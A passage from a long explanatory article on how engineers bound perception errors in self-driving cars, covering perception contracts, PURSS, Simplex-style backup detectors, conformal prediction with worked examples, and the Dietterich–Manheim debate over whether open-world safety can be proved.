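More than 90% did in several of the smallest cells, but few did in a band of cells through the middle of the range, because the goal required that the car's steering error never grow. Hsieh and colleagues consider this a minor problem, since a car near the centre of that band is already well placed and pointing along the lane. But this means the proof is weakest in the position where a car spends most of its time. A different measure of steering error shrank the band to a spot around the centre, which suggests that a better goal could remove much of the problem.

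Contracts can also help engineers decide where a vehicle should operate. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studied an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates. Its algorithm found the positions and conditions in which the proof holds, and identified others, such as a low sun, that could make the system unsafe. An operator can then avoid landing into a low sun, a risk that a network's average accuracy would not reveal.

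### A contract in use on the road

A contract starts from the true state, which a moving car does not know. Miao and colleagues therefore start from the perception system's report. Their software finds all the true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts as if the riskiest one were real. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) similarly proposes going from a perceived value to a limit on its error.

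Miao and colleagues tested their method in the driving simulator CARLA, on a car that had to keep its lane and a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. A depth camera and two neural networks supplied its measurements. They trained another network on 5,000 pairs of true states and measurements from three hours of simulated driving, to learn which true states were possible given each measurement. They combined three road shapes, three controllers and six kinds of weather into 54 scenarios.

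| What the controller used | Safe scenarios out of 54 |
|---|---|
| The true state | 54 |
| The networks' report | 9 |
| The riskiest state that fits the report | 42 |

Without correction, the car was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios. The researchers chose severe fog and rain for the rest, so the 45 failures don't show how often the car would typically fail. The correction made 33 of those 45 scenarios safe, and in those 33 the car took on average only 2.8% longer to finish than with perfect perception.

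In the other 12, the set of possible states did not always contain the true one, so the proof did not apply. Nine of the 12 used the same steering controller, and none used the simplest one, although the perception networks and the contract were the same throughout. This may be because some controllers steered the car into positions where the contract was less accurate. If so, engineers would have to retest conformance whenever they change the controller.

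On new test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. At ten readings a second, an 8.8% failure rate would mean nearly one failure per second. Most failures were presumably harmless, since most of the corrected runs ended safely, but the theorem does not guarantee safety when the set misses the true state.

Missed objects create another difficulty. If the detector can miss a car 30 m ahead in fog, it can report "nothing ahead" whether or not the road is empty. A contract that allows for such misses therefore makes the car slow down in fog even when the road is empty. Excluding them from the contract would avoid this slowdown but leave out the most dangerous kind of error.

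### Taking only actions that are safe under every description

*PURSS* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) extends Mobileye's RSS rules to account for perception uncertainty. The perception system gives the planner a *credible set*, a collection of scene descriptions that contains the true one with a chosen probability α. The planner may take only actions that RSS allows under every description in the set.

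For a measurement, the credible set is a range. Salay and colleagues give the example of a front car measured at 30 m/s with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. The range is 29 to 31 m/s at 68% confidence and 28 to 32 m/s at 95%. The planner has to allow for the slowest speed in the range. In the earlier example of two cars at 30 m/s, this increases the safe gap from 79 m to 83 m at 68% confidence and 86 m at 95%.

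When the uncertainty is about an object's type, the credible set is a list of possible types. Suppose someone has just appeared from behind a parked van, 6 m to the side of the car's path and heading towards it. The detector cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist, and the tracker has no speed estimate yet. Assume that a pedestrian crosses at 1 to 2 m/s and a cyclist at 4 to 6 m/s, that the car's path is 2 m wide, and that a bicycle is 2 m long. A pedestrian could then be in the path between 3 and 8 seconds from now, and a cyclist between 1 and 2.5 seconds from now. The car is 5 m long, 20 m from the crossing point and travelling at 10 m/s.

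| Action | When the car occupies the crossing point | Safe if a pedestrian? | Safe if a cyclist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going at 10 m/s | 2.0 to 2.5 s | Yes | No |
| Brake to 5 m/s at 5 m/s², then continue | 3.5 to 4.5 s | No | Yes |
| Stop before the crossing point | Never | Yes | Yes |

Under PURSS, the car must stop, which takes braking at only about 2.5 m/s². Treating every object of uncertain type as a pedestrian would be unsafe here because neither type is always more dangerous.

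The planner may ignore the cyclist only if that possibility is unlikely enough. Suppose the classifier gives a 99.995% probability that the object is a pedestrian. The car may keep going if the engineers accept an error of one in 10,000, but it must stop if they accept only one in a billion. The classifier's probabilities also have to be calibrated, and its list of possible objects has to include the right one. If the object is a child on an electric scooter, an action that is safe for pedestrians and cyclists may not be safe for the child.

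Czarnecki's slide presentation *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, which predates the *PURSS* paper, assigns different confidence levels to different questions. The perception system may be wrong only once in a billion about whether something obstructs the lane, and must give its distance to within 5 cm. It may be wrong once in 10,000 about whether the obstruction is a vehicle or a stationary object, and must give the distance to within 25 cm and the speed to within 0.5 m/s. The second requirement can be looser because a car that detects something in its lane can stop without identifying it. Identifying it as a moving vehicle lets the car follow it instead.

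The stricter requirement is very hard to meet. Czarnecki wrote that engineers could not yet assure machine learning to the level needed to avoid collisions, and suggested using it to reduce risks further ahead. A confidence level differs from an hourly failure rate. A planner that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so one error per billion decisions could mean up to 36,000 errors in a billion hours. Mobileye's original target was one dangerous error in a billion hours.

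PURSS also gives a way to judge which perception errors matter. As Hoss and colleagues explain, an error creates a risk if it permits an action that the correct description would rule out. In the example, mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian is dangerous because it lets the car keep going.

Sometimes no action is safe under all the possible descriptions. *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (2021) uses the same overlap of permitted actions, but adds a second method for when the controller cannot tell which action to take. This method calculates new settings for an action, which might include how hard to brake, so that the action is safe in all the possible states.

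### Choosing the risk directly

A 95% range for the front car's speed leaves out 2.5% at each end, but only the lower end is dangerous, because a slower front car needs less distance to stop. The chance that the 86 m gap is too small is therefore about 2.5%, not 5%. Having several uncertain measurements makes the relationship between the confidence level and the risk harder to work out.

*Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that lets engineers set the acceptable risk directly. A *safety envelope* is the space that a rule such as RSS requires around the car. The method limits the probability that the car applies a smaller envelope than it would need with perfect perception. If the speed error in the example follows a bell curve, accepting a 5% risk requires a gap of about 85 m. The gap rises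 to 90 m for a risk of one in 1,000 and 99 m for one in a billion.

Bernhard and colleagues compared their method with several other safety designs in a simulated motorway merge. According to fortiss, a research institute in Munich, the method let them adjust safety and performance through the chosen risk level and the amount of perception uncertainty. This makes the trade-off explicit, but the fortiss summary gives no figures for collisions or completed merges. The bell curve is also least reliable at very small risks. The 99 m gap assumes a speed estimate that is wrong by six standard deviations, and few engineers have enough data to know how often that happens.

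*Control barrier functions* use similar reasoning to limit a vehicle's commands from moment to moment. Engineers define a function B, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a minimum clearance, that is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary. A filter adjusts any command that would make B fall too quickly, so that the vehicle can approach the boundary but not cross it. If the estimated state x̂ may be wrong by up to ε, and each unit of error changes B by at most L, then the true value of B is at least B(x̂) − Lε. A robust filter uses this lower bound in place of B(x̂).

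Such a filter can be so conservative that the car cannot move. A car 1.8 m wide, centred in a 3 m gap between parked lorries, has 0.6 m on each side. If its position estimate may be off by 0.7 m, the filter finds no safe way through. *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control* (Van Dolderen, 2025), a master's thesis from Delft, describes such deadlocks in narrow passages and proposes a filter that adapts to the confidence in the estimate.

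### A simple detector that can overrule the learned one

Engineers can also leave the learned perception system as it is and add a second detector simple enough to analyse completely. The idea comes from the *Simplex* architecture, which pairs a complex controller with a simple, verified backup, much as Hasuo recommends for RSS. *Perception Simplex* (2022) uses this pairing to detect obstacles that the learned system has missed.

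The added detector only has to locate obstacles, without determining their type or full size or reading signs. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) counts an obstacle as detected if the software can estimate its distance to within a fixed error and draw a line on the road that the car must not cross. The detector uses fixed geometric rules to group laser points into objects. *Perception Simplex* uses lidar partly because lidar errors grow in proportion to distance, while those of a pair of cameras grow with the square of the distance.

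Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, summarize the guarantee in one formula. The detector is certain to find an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and on the detector's settings. Suppose, for illustration, that k is 0.01 and b is 0.3 m. At 50 m, the guarantee then covers obstacles at least 0.8 m tall, and at 20 m it covers those at least 0.5 m tall. It never covers anything under 0.3 m, which could include a person lying on the road.

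The formula also gives a maximum safe speed. If the car responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², it can stop within 50 m from 78 km/h, but to stop within 20 m it can go no faster than 46 km/h. A car that has to stop for obstacles 0.5 m tall must therefore drive much more slowly than one that only has to stop for obstacles 0.8 m tall.

The guarantee holds only if the lidar works properly and the obstacle is stationary or moving away from the car. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adds that *Perception Simplex* assumes the vehicle's control capabilities never change. A car brakes less effectively on a wet road than on a dry one, so designers must either assume the worst case or have the car measure its grip as it drives.

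These conditions exclude a pedestrian who is crossing the road, such as Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. A detector of this kind might still have helped in practice, because it ignores an object's type, so the repeated changes of classification would not have affected it. But lidar geometry cannot show that a traffic light is red or that a ramp is closed.

*Perception Simplex* can only stop the car, and it cannot determine whether an obstacle is in the car's own lane. Bansal and colleagues address both problems by letting the safety layer and the learned system exchange information. When the learned planner produces an unsafe action, the safety layer sends it the obstacle's location and requests a new plan, stopping the car only if that plan is also unsafe. The safety layer also uses the lane markings detected by the learned system, so it can brake for an obstacle in the car's lane but only release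 the throttle for one in the next lane.

The researchers tested using lane markings in the CARLA simulator, in clear daylight with no other traffic. They made the learned system ignore a stationary obstacle and ran each design ten times. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the learned system on its own crashed every time, while both Simplex designs always stopped. With the obstacle beside the lane, no design crashed, but *Perception Simplex* finished the route once and *Synergistic Simplex* finished it seven times. In a separate simulator, a planner that received the obstacle's position found a way to finish in 29 of 39 runs.

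The safety layer uses lane markings from a learned system, but Bansal and colleagues prove that it still prevents a collision when obstacle detection is the only function that fails, provided that neither lane detection nor obstacle detection depends on the other. If both fail, neither Simplex design guarantees safety, and the newer one, *Synergistic Simplex*, does worse than *Perception Simplex*. Suppose a lane error leads to an unsafe action 20% of the time, a missed obstacle does so 90% of the time unless the safety layer steps in, and a lane error misleads the newer design's safety layer half the time. By their formulas, the chance of an unsafe action when both fail is 92% without a safety layer, 20% with *Perception Simplex* and 56% with *Synergistic Simplex*.

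Lane estimation and obstacle detection may fail together more often than this argument suggests. The learned system in the CARLA tests was a single end-to-end model, and in such models the lane and obstacle outputs often share their early layers. A fault in those layers could both hide an obstacle and misplace the lane. The proof requires that the safety layer not use any information that obstacle detection relies on, but a lane estimate from shared layers would indirectly include such information.

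*Certified Control* (2021), from MIT, the Toyota Research Institute and the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil, divides the work between a learned controller and a small verified monitor. The controller has to supply evidence, called a certificate, that its action is safe, and the monitor checks it. For example, the controller might select lidar points that show a clear lane, and the monitor might check that they lie close enough together to leave no room for a car between them. The monitor does no perception, so it can be simple and fast. Engineers can formally verify its check of the lidar evidence, but safety still depends on the lidar, the brakes and the rule for what counts as a clear lane. A certificate for a green light would be much harder to design, because a simple geometric check cannot confirm what a light means.

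### Whether the limit holds

A contract gives perception engineers a specific requirement they can test without waiting for a crash, because the network's output for any image whose true state is known either meets the contract or violates it. But Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that they have "shifted" the problem from verifying the network to showing that the contract describes it correctly. They rely on statistics to show this and do not attempt to prove it.

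The statistics require many images. If engineers test 300 independent images in one cell and find no violations, they can be 95% confident that the violation rate there is below about 1%. To lower that limit to one in a million, they would need about 3 million images, or 480 million for all 160 cells, which cover only lane keeping on straight roads. *Conformal prediction* is a more careful way to derive a limit from a sample, but it also relies on new images resembling the old ones.

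The result also depends on which images the engineers choose. When Hsieh and colleagues tested only two-lane roads instead of a mixture, more of the network's reports fell within the contract, although the network had not changed. They warn against reading the share of acceptable reports as the probability that the car is safe, because nobody knows how closely the test images match those on real roads. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) proposes a way to measure this mismatch, using a model of the system with ranges of probabilities instead of exact values. According to TEA Lab (2025), a University of Florida group that developed the method with researchers in Illinois, engineers first use the model to obtain a safety guarantee and then estimate how well it applies to the real world.

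Somebody also has to decide which conditions to test. Miao and colleagues rely on experts to name the environmental factors that matter most, such as fog and light. An expert might not think of a charred trailer or a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road, and then the contract would not cover how the network responds to them. Boeing, which has worked with Mitra on landing aircraft, faces the same difficulty. Its chief AI technologist, Dragos Margineantu, told Quanta Magazine that one of the biggest challenges is determining how uncertain the engineers' own estimates are, because most errors come from things they wrongly think they know.

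## The case for statistical bounds on perception error

A perception contract protects a car only if its limit on perception error is realistic. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that calculates this limit from measured errors. It does not require a model of how the perception network works or rely on the network's reported confidence.

### Taking a margin from past errors

Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead, and engineers have 199 recorded situations that they did not use to train it. They know the true distances, so they calculate the network's errors and sort them from smallest to largest. For a 5% error allowance, they take the 190th smallest error as the margin. If that error is 1.8 m and the network later reports 50 m, the car allows for any distance from 48.2 m to 51.8 m. This version of the method is called *split* conformal prediction because engineers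 split their data between training the network and setting the margin, a step known as calibration.

With n held-out errors and an allowance of α, the margin is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here n is 199 and α is 0.05, so k is 200 × 0.95 = 190. If nothing sets the new situation apart from the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in a ranking with the 199 old errors. It therefore has a 95% chance of ranking among the lowest 190 and so falling within the margin.

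The condition that makes all the places equally likely is *exchangeability*, meaning that the cases would be just as probable in any other order. Independent cases from the same source satisfy it. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the guarantee as

1 − α ≤ P(the margin covers the new error) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

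The upper limit also requires that no two errors tie.

The margin can still vary with the network's own uncertainty estimate. Engineers divide each past error by the standard deviation that the network reported for it, then take the 190th smallest ratio. If the errors follow a bell curve and the network reports their spread correctly, the ratio is about 2. If the network always reports half the true spread, the ratio is about 4, which corrects the mistake. If the reported spread is unrelated to the errors, the margins will be too wide in easy cases and too narrow in hard ones, but they will cover 95% of errors overall.

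The same approach would have helped in the earlier camera and lidar example, where the filter's 90% range of 1.6 m either side was too narrow because the sensors' errors were correlated. A margin taken from the fused estimate's past errors would be about 1.9 m, and engineers could calculate it without knowing about the correlation.

The 95% coverage is an average over all the sets of 199 cases the engineers might have collected. About one set in ten gives a margin that fails more than 7% of the time. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (Dong, Wu and Fang, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to calibrate to a stricter level. With 199 cases, using the 194th smallest error as the margin instead of the 190th gives about 94% confidence that the margin covers at least 95% of future errors.

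### Rare errors, long drives and mixed conditions

The margin is always one of the errors in the sample, so the smallest failure rate that n cases can support is 1/(n + 1). With 199 cases, that is one in 200. If the allowed failure rate is any smaller, the formula gives an infinite margin. A bound that fails once in a million needs 999,999 independent cases, and the margin is then the largest error among them. A margin calculated from one such sample has a 37% chance of failing more often than once in a million. Cutting that chance to 5% takes about 3 million cases, the same number needed to test a perception contract to that level.

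A guarantee for one frame is also much weaker than a guarantee for a drive, because it doesn't specify whether failures are independent or come in long runs. Suppose the margin fails in 5% of frames. Over 100 frames, or ten seconds of driving, the chance that it holds in every frame is 0.6% if failures are independent, but could be as high as 95% if they come in long runs.

Engineers can cover all 100 frames with a *union bound*, which adds up the chances of failure in each frame. To keep the total at 5%, they can allow only 0.05% per frame, which requires at least 1,999 cases. An hour at ten frames a second would require at least 719,999. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that this approach soon makes the margins too wide to be practical.

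A low average failure rate can hide a high rate in some conditions, as with the detector that was overconfident in fog. If 10% of driving is in heavy rain, a margin that fails 5% of the time overall could fail 41% of the time in rain and 1% otherwise. Engineers can calibrate separately for rain if they have enough rainy cases, but statisticians have proved that no method can give every situation its own guarantee from finite data without further assumptions.

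### Treating a whole drive as one case

For long drives, a neater solution than the union bound is to record only the largest error in each drive and apply the method to those errors. With 199 drives, the 190th smallest of these errors bounds the error in every frame of a new drive with 95% probability. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses this approach to bound errors in a vehicle's estimate of its own state. Errors within a drive may depend on one another in any way, as long as the drives are exchangeable. Engineers need recordings of the true state throughout each calibration drive.

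With a single bound, one difficult corner can determine the margin for the entire route. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the car's possible states into regions, such as parts of a track, and give each region its own bound on perception error. For each region, they take the largest error that each drive produced there. They also divide the allowed 5% probability that any bound fails among the regions, so that all the bounds hold for the whole drive with 95% probability.

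A verification program then uses these bounds in a formal proof. It calculates, step by step, every state the car could reach if perception errors stay within the bounds, and checks that none of those states is unsafe. The result is similar to a perception contract, but its limits come from data and it has a stated probability of failing.

Geng and colleagues tried this on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses lidar to round a corner. They collected 4,000 runs of each and kept half for testing. The table compares results from their regions with those from an earlier method, whose bounds vary with the time elapsed in the run, and a smaller set of reachable states means a tighter proof.

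| System and method | Test runs within the bounds | Size of the reachable states | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, 7 regions | 95.2% | 4.36 | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car, bounds by time | 94.2% | 5.51 | 48 hours |
| Racing car, 9 regions | 97.5% | 2.456 m² | 213 hours |
| Racing car, bounds by time | 94.6% | 2.469 m² | 196 hours |

The regions shrank the set of reachable states by 21% for Mountain Car but by only 0.5% for the racing car. They also increased the racing car's proven minimum distance from the walls from 20 cm to 21 cm. Computing time is a bigger obstacle to using this method on a road, since verifying five seconds of driving around one corner took almost nine days.

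The Mountain Car network was trained on clear images, but the researchers blurred the images in all 4,000 runs. The bounds still held because the calibration runs were as blurred as the test runs. The guarantee would not have applied if they had calibrated on clear images and tested on blurred ones.

### Bounding boxes, clearances and warnings

On a public road, a perception system also has to locate other road users. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) bounded errors in the boxes that a detector draws around objects in camera images. They used three driving datasets, KITTI (1,589 detections), BDD (37,189) and CODA (4,931), and set margins from 80% of each.

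A box has four coordinates, and the researchers allowed a 10% error rate for each. By the union bound, this guarantees only that at least 60% of boxes will be right in all four. In the tests, between 69% and 75% were. An engineer who wants a 90% guarantee for the whole box can allow only a 2.5% error rate per coordinate, which makes the margins wider. Dong and colleagues avoid splitting the error rate among coordinates. They fit an ellipse to each obstacle's laser points and calculate how much it must grow to contain all the true points. This gives one number per obstacle, but they have tested the method only in simulation.

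Ries and colleagues also let each margin grow or shrink with the network's estimate of noise. They measured tightness by overlap, the area shared by the widened box and the true box divided by the total area they cover.

| Dataset | Overlap, fixed margins | Overlap, scaled margins | Whole boxes covered, fixed | Whole boxes covered, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 75.0% | 80.4% | 75% | 72% |
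| BDD | 43.2% | 46.2% | 74% | 72% |
| CODA | 44.8% | 50.6% | 72% | 70% |

The detector used on CODA was trained on BDD, so the CODA data was unfamiliar. The margins still met the 60% guarantee because the researchers had calibrated them on CODA. This result is useful to a company that can collect labelled data in a new city before using an existing detector there. It does not show that margins calibrated in the old city would hold in the new one.

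Margins around boxes also don't account for missed objects, because a detector that misses a pedestrian produces no box to widen. One way to include such errors is to bound a quantity computed later, during planning. Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, bound the clearance between the car's planned path and other road users. They compare the clearance the planner predicts with the clearance recorded traffic would have left, which captures the error when the planner misses a cyclist who appears in the recording.

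The experiment used 300 drives from the nuPlan dataset, 100 each from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, with one four-second plan from each drive. Half the drives were used to set the margin and the other half to test it. Subtracting the margin from the planner's predicted clearance gives a lower bound on clearance, and a path is certified if that bound is not negative. The "single forecast" rows use one prediction of how traffic will move. The "worst 10%" rows average the least favourable tenth of many sampled predictions.

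| Target | Predicted clearance based on | Margin | Bound held | Paths certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Single forecast | 1.43 m | 93.3% | 68.7% |
| 90% | Worst 10% | 0.03 m | 96.7% | 87.3% |
| 95% | Single forecast | 3.66 m | 96.7% | 40.7% |
| 95% | Worst 10% | 0.24 m | 97.3% | 84.0% |

The drop from 1.43 m to 0.03 m makes the improvement look larger than it is, because averaging the worst forecasts already lowers the predicted clearance. The share of certified paths is a fairer comparison, and it also rose considerably.

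When Chang and Ahmed calibrated each city separately at the 90% target, the single-forecast margin was 0.15 m in Pittsburgh, 0.66 m in Boston and 2.70 m in Singapore. The pooled margin of 1.43 m may therefore be too wide in Pittsburgh and too narrow in Singapore. But each city had only 50 calibration drives, so its margin is the fifth-largest error, and chance could explain some of the difference.

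The guarantee also limits the share of all drives in which a path is both certified and unsafe, not the share of certified paths that are unsafe. If the method certified only 20% of paths, half of those could be unsafe without exceeding a 10% allowance. At most three of the 150 test drives had a certified path that would have overlapped with another road user. Chang and Ahmed do not claim a guarantee for continuous driving, which would require calibrating the complete driving system on whole drives.

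*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds how often a safety monitor misses a dangerous plan. The monitor is a vision-language model that looks at a camera image with the planned path drawn on it and judges whether the path is safe. The researchers tested it on 15,321 frames from the CARLA simulator. In 2,489 of those frames, following the path for 2.5 seconds would cause a collision.

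An overall 90% guarantee would be almost useless here. Only 16% of the frames were unsafe, so a monitor could miss 60% of those and still be right 90% of the time. Marques and colleagues therefore calibrate safe and unsafe cases separately and give more weight to past scenes that resemble the current one. At a 90% target, this raised the share of unsafe paths that the monitor flagged from 4.6% to 89.6% with one model, and from 39.1% to 88.4% with another.

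However, the monitor also flagged 51.8% of safe paths with the first model and 44.5% with the second. With the first model, only about one alarm in four was real, and that share would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, where unsafe plans are much rarer than in this test. Weighting similar scenes raised detection with that model by 12 percentage points but false alarms by 24, so some of the benefit may come simply from sounding the alarm more readily. Neighbouring video frames also resemble each other, and the test scenarios differed from the calibration scenarios. Both break exchangeability, so the detection rates are not guaranteed.

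### Margins that adapt while driving

A difference between calibration and use, or *distribution shift*, is hard to avoid on the road. *Adaptive conformal inference* responds to it by changing the margin after every result. In the version that Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse, the update is

new margin = old margin + η × (miss − α)

where "miss" is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 if it did not, and η sets the size of each step. With α = 5% and η = 0.2 m, the margin grows by 19 cm after a miss and shrinks by 1 cm after a success. One miss therefore balances 19 successes.

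This method holds the long-run failure rate near 5% for any sequence of errors, exchangeable or not. If errors never exceed 10 m, the number of failures can differ from 5% of the frames by at most 51. After an hour at ten frames a second, the failure rate is therefore within 0.15 percentage points of the target.

The failures can still come at the worst time. Suppose the margin is 1 m in clear weather and the car drives into fog, where errors jump to 3 m. The margin catches up only after 11 misses, which take 1.1 seconds, and at 15 m/s the car travels more than 16 m in that time. If the fog then clears and the next 209 frames have no misses, the failure rate is exactly 5% again. A margin that was infinite in 19 frames out of 20 and zero in the other would also have a failure rate of about 5%, but it would provide no information about the road.

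A larger step would shorten the delay but make the margin less stable. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes the original version of the method, which adjusts the error allowance instead of the margin. After enough misses, the allowance drops to zero and the margin becomes infinite, which for a car would presumably mean stopping.

Gui and colleagues prove that forcing the average miss rate too close to its target makes individual moments less reliable. Even a perfect 5% margin would produce more misses in some periods than in others. In an hour it would produce about 1,800 misses, typically give or take 41 if they are independent. To keep the count closer to 1,800 than chance would, a method has to narrow the margin after a period with few misses, even though nothing about the road has changed. This loss of reliability appears once the average has to approach its target faster than 1/√T,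 where T is the number of frames. At slower rates, a method can use ordinary conformal margins and override them only when the number of misses drifts too far from the target.

Adaptive methods also need to check whether each estimate was right, but a moving car rarely has true distances to check against. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses the next observation instead. The software predicts how safe an action will be, takes the action, and recalculates the safety score from what the sensors then detect. If its predictions have overestimated safety, it switches to a cautious backup controller sooner. In simulations that included a simple model of a car, this led to fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

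The same learned system produces both scores, though, so if it misses an obstacle both times, no error appears. The researchers also do not prove that the backup controller is safe, and call the result a "soft safety guarantee".

### Few assumptions, openly stated

Supporters can reply that every safety argument depends on assumptions, and that conformal prediction requires unusually few. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates stress in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) that the basic guarantee holds for small samples and for any model, however badly it fits. Other methods often require more assumptions. For example, the 99 m following distance in the previous section depended on the errors being normally distributed.

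The main assumption, exchangeability, is also specific enough to test. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe ways to test it as data arrive, and to reweight old cases when engineers know how conditions have changed. If fog makes up 2% of the calibration data but 10% of winter driving, each foggy case should count more than five times as much as a clear one. Reweighting works only for changes that engineers can identify and measure.

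This reply convincingly defends the mathematics, but a clearly stated assumption can still be false on the road. The guarantee also applies to a fixed system, and companies update their software often. They can use old recordings to recalculate the margins for a new detector, but not for a new planner. Mobileye makes a similar argument about testing.

The guarantees in these studies also hold with a probability of only 90% or 95%, far below what a driverless fleet needs. If 1,000 cars each make ten drives a day and a bound holds for 95% of drives, it can fail on 500 drives every day. Most of those failures would probably be harmless, since an error can exceed its margin without causing a crash, but the car needs another safeguard for the rest.

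## The case that safety on open roads cannot be proved

A conformal margin holds only if new situations resemble recorded ones, and a perception contract covers only the conditions someone thought to list. Tom Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University and a pioneer of machine learning, thinks no method can avoid such assumptions. He said so in a 2024 online discussion of an essay by the risk researcher David Manheim, who had used self-driving cars to show that safety proofs can work in the physical world. Instead of a proof, engineers who share Dietterich's view usually offer a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

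### Dietterich's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To act safely, a car has to know when its perception is unsure, so that it can be cautious.
2. In an unfamiliar situation, it can know this only if its internal representation separates unfamiliar things from familiar ones.
3. Nobody can guarantee that a representation does this.
4. Therefore nobody can prove that a car is safe in an open world, where new kinds of things keep turning up.

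A network trained to tell cars, cyclists and pedestrians apart learns a representation, which is a set of features that help with that task, and discards much of the other information in the image. If a person in a carnival costume produces the same features as a litter bin, no later check that uses only those features can separate the two. Keeping every pixel would avoid this loss, but then almost every image would look new and the car could never classify anything with confidence.

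Dietterich considers noise in familiar situations a solved problem. He also thinks that standard statistical methods can detect unfamiliar things once the features separate them from familiar ones, so the difficulty lies in the third premise. He believes that premise but does not prove it. Research so far gives little reason to doubt it. *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026), which combines several warning signs into one anomaly score, repeats a 2021 survey's conclusion that detecting unknown anomalies is "largely unsolved". Dietterich sees the same problem in predicting what others will do, because toddlers and deer move unpredictably and companies keep selling new kinds of scooter.

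The first premise is too strong. The lidar detector in *Perception Simplex* stops the car for any stationary obstacle above a certain height, whether or not anything like it appeared in training, and without having to identify the obstacle as unfamiliar. A proof can therefore cover some unfamiliar objects, as long as stopping is safe and the danger depends only on where the object is.

### A guarantee for things nobody has labelled

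Dietterich's own research also qualifies the third premise. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018), which he co-wrote, presents an algorithm that detects a chosen share, such as 95%, of objects from categories missing from the training data. The algorithm requires one sample of only familiar objects and one unlabeled sample that also contains some unfamiliar ones.

An anomaly detector gives every object a score, and the car raises an alarm above some threshold t. Let α be the share of unfamiliar objects in the mixed sample. Let C(t) and M(t) be the shares of the clean and mixed samples that score below the threshold. The share of unfamiliar objects that the alarm misses is then

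U(t) = (M(t) − (1 − α) × C(t)) / α

Suppose 2% of the mixed sample is unfamiliar, 90% of the clean sample scores below the threshold, and 88.3% of the mixed sample does. Then U, the share of unfamiliar objects that score below the threshold, is (0.883 − 0.98 × 0.90) / 0.02 = 0.05. The alarm therefore catches 95% of unfamiliar objects, but it also goes off for 10% of familiar ones.

The result depends on a small difference. If the alarm missed no unfamiliar objects, M would be 88.2% instead of 88.3%. With 100,000 objects in the mixed sample, the sampling error in M would be about as large as that difference. Engineers also need to know α, or at least an upper limit on it.

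In theory the guarantee holds however bad the anomaly detector is, but a bad detector makes it useless. If unfamiliar objects get the same scores as familiar ones, the only way to catch 95% of them is to raise the alarm for 95% of all objects. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of unfamiliar object in the mixed sample, which excludes a vehicle that first goes on sale next year. A narrower version of Dietterich's premise therefore still holds: nobody can guarantee a useful alarm for things unlike any that the engineers have collected, labelled or not.

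### Manheim's narrower claim

Manheim argued that his plan would produce a car that does not cause crashes if its sensors work and other road users behave lawfully. He did not claim to prove that the car is safe in every sense. The plan starts with a small, formally verified operating-system core. It adds measured failure rates for the sensors, then uses the RSS rules to restrict what the learned driving software may do. He treated sensor failure as an ordinary reliability problem, to be handled with redundancy and fault detection, and dealt with deliberate attacks separately.

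Manheim agreed in his reply to Dietterich that nobody can prove safety in an open world in general, but denied that this affects his narrow claim. Dietterich suggested the label "provable safety modulo assumptions", with progress measured by how far engineers can reduce the assumptions. Manheim liked the idea and retitled his essay to match.

The two are compatible on these points, since one denies that an unconditional proof is possible and the other offers a conditional one. But they disagree about whether perception errors are like brake failures. Dietterich said that safety engineering has traditionally relied on failure probabilities for parts such as brakes and engines, and that this approach is hard to extend to perception.

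Dietterich has the stronger argument. A detector's error rate depends on both the detector and the objects it encounters. Suppose it misses one in a million familiar objects and one in ten unfamiliar ones. If one object in 100,000 is unfamiliar, it misses about two in a million overall. If one in 1,000 is unfamiliar, it misses about 101 in a million, roughly 50 times as many, even though no part has worn out or broken. Brake performance also depends on conditions, but engineers know most of the conditions that matter and can reproduce them on a test rig.

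In the Tempe crash, the radar and lidar both detected Elaine Herzberg early enough for the car to stop, so the sensors worked in the ordinary sense. For Manheim's claim to be true, "the sensors work" has to mean that the whole sensing state is correct, including what each object is and where it is going. Manheim is therefore assuming something that Dietterich says nobody can guarantee.

### From the model to the road

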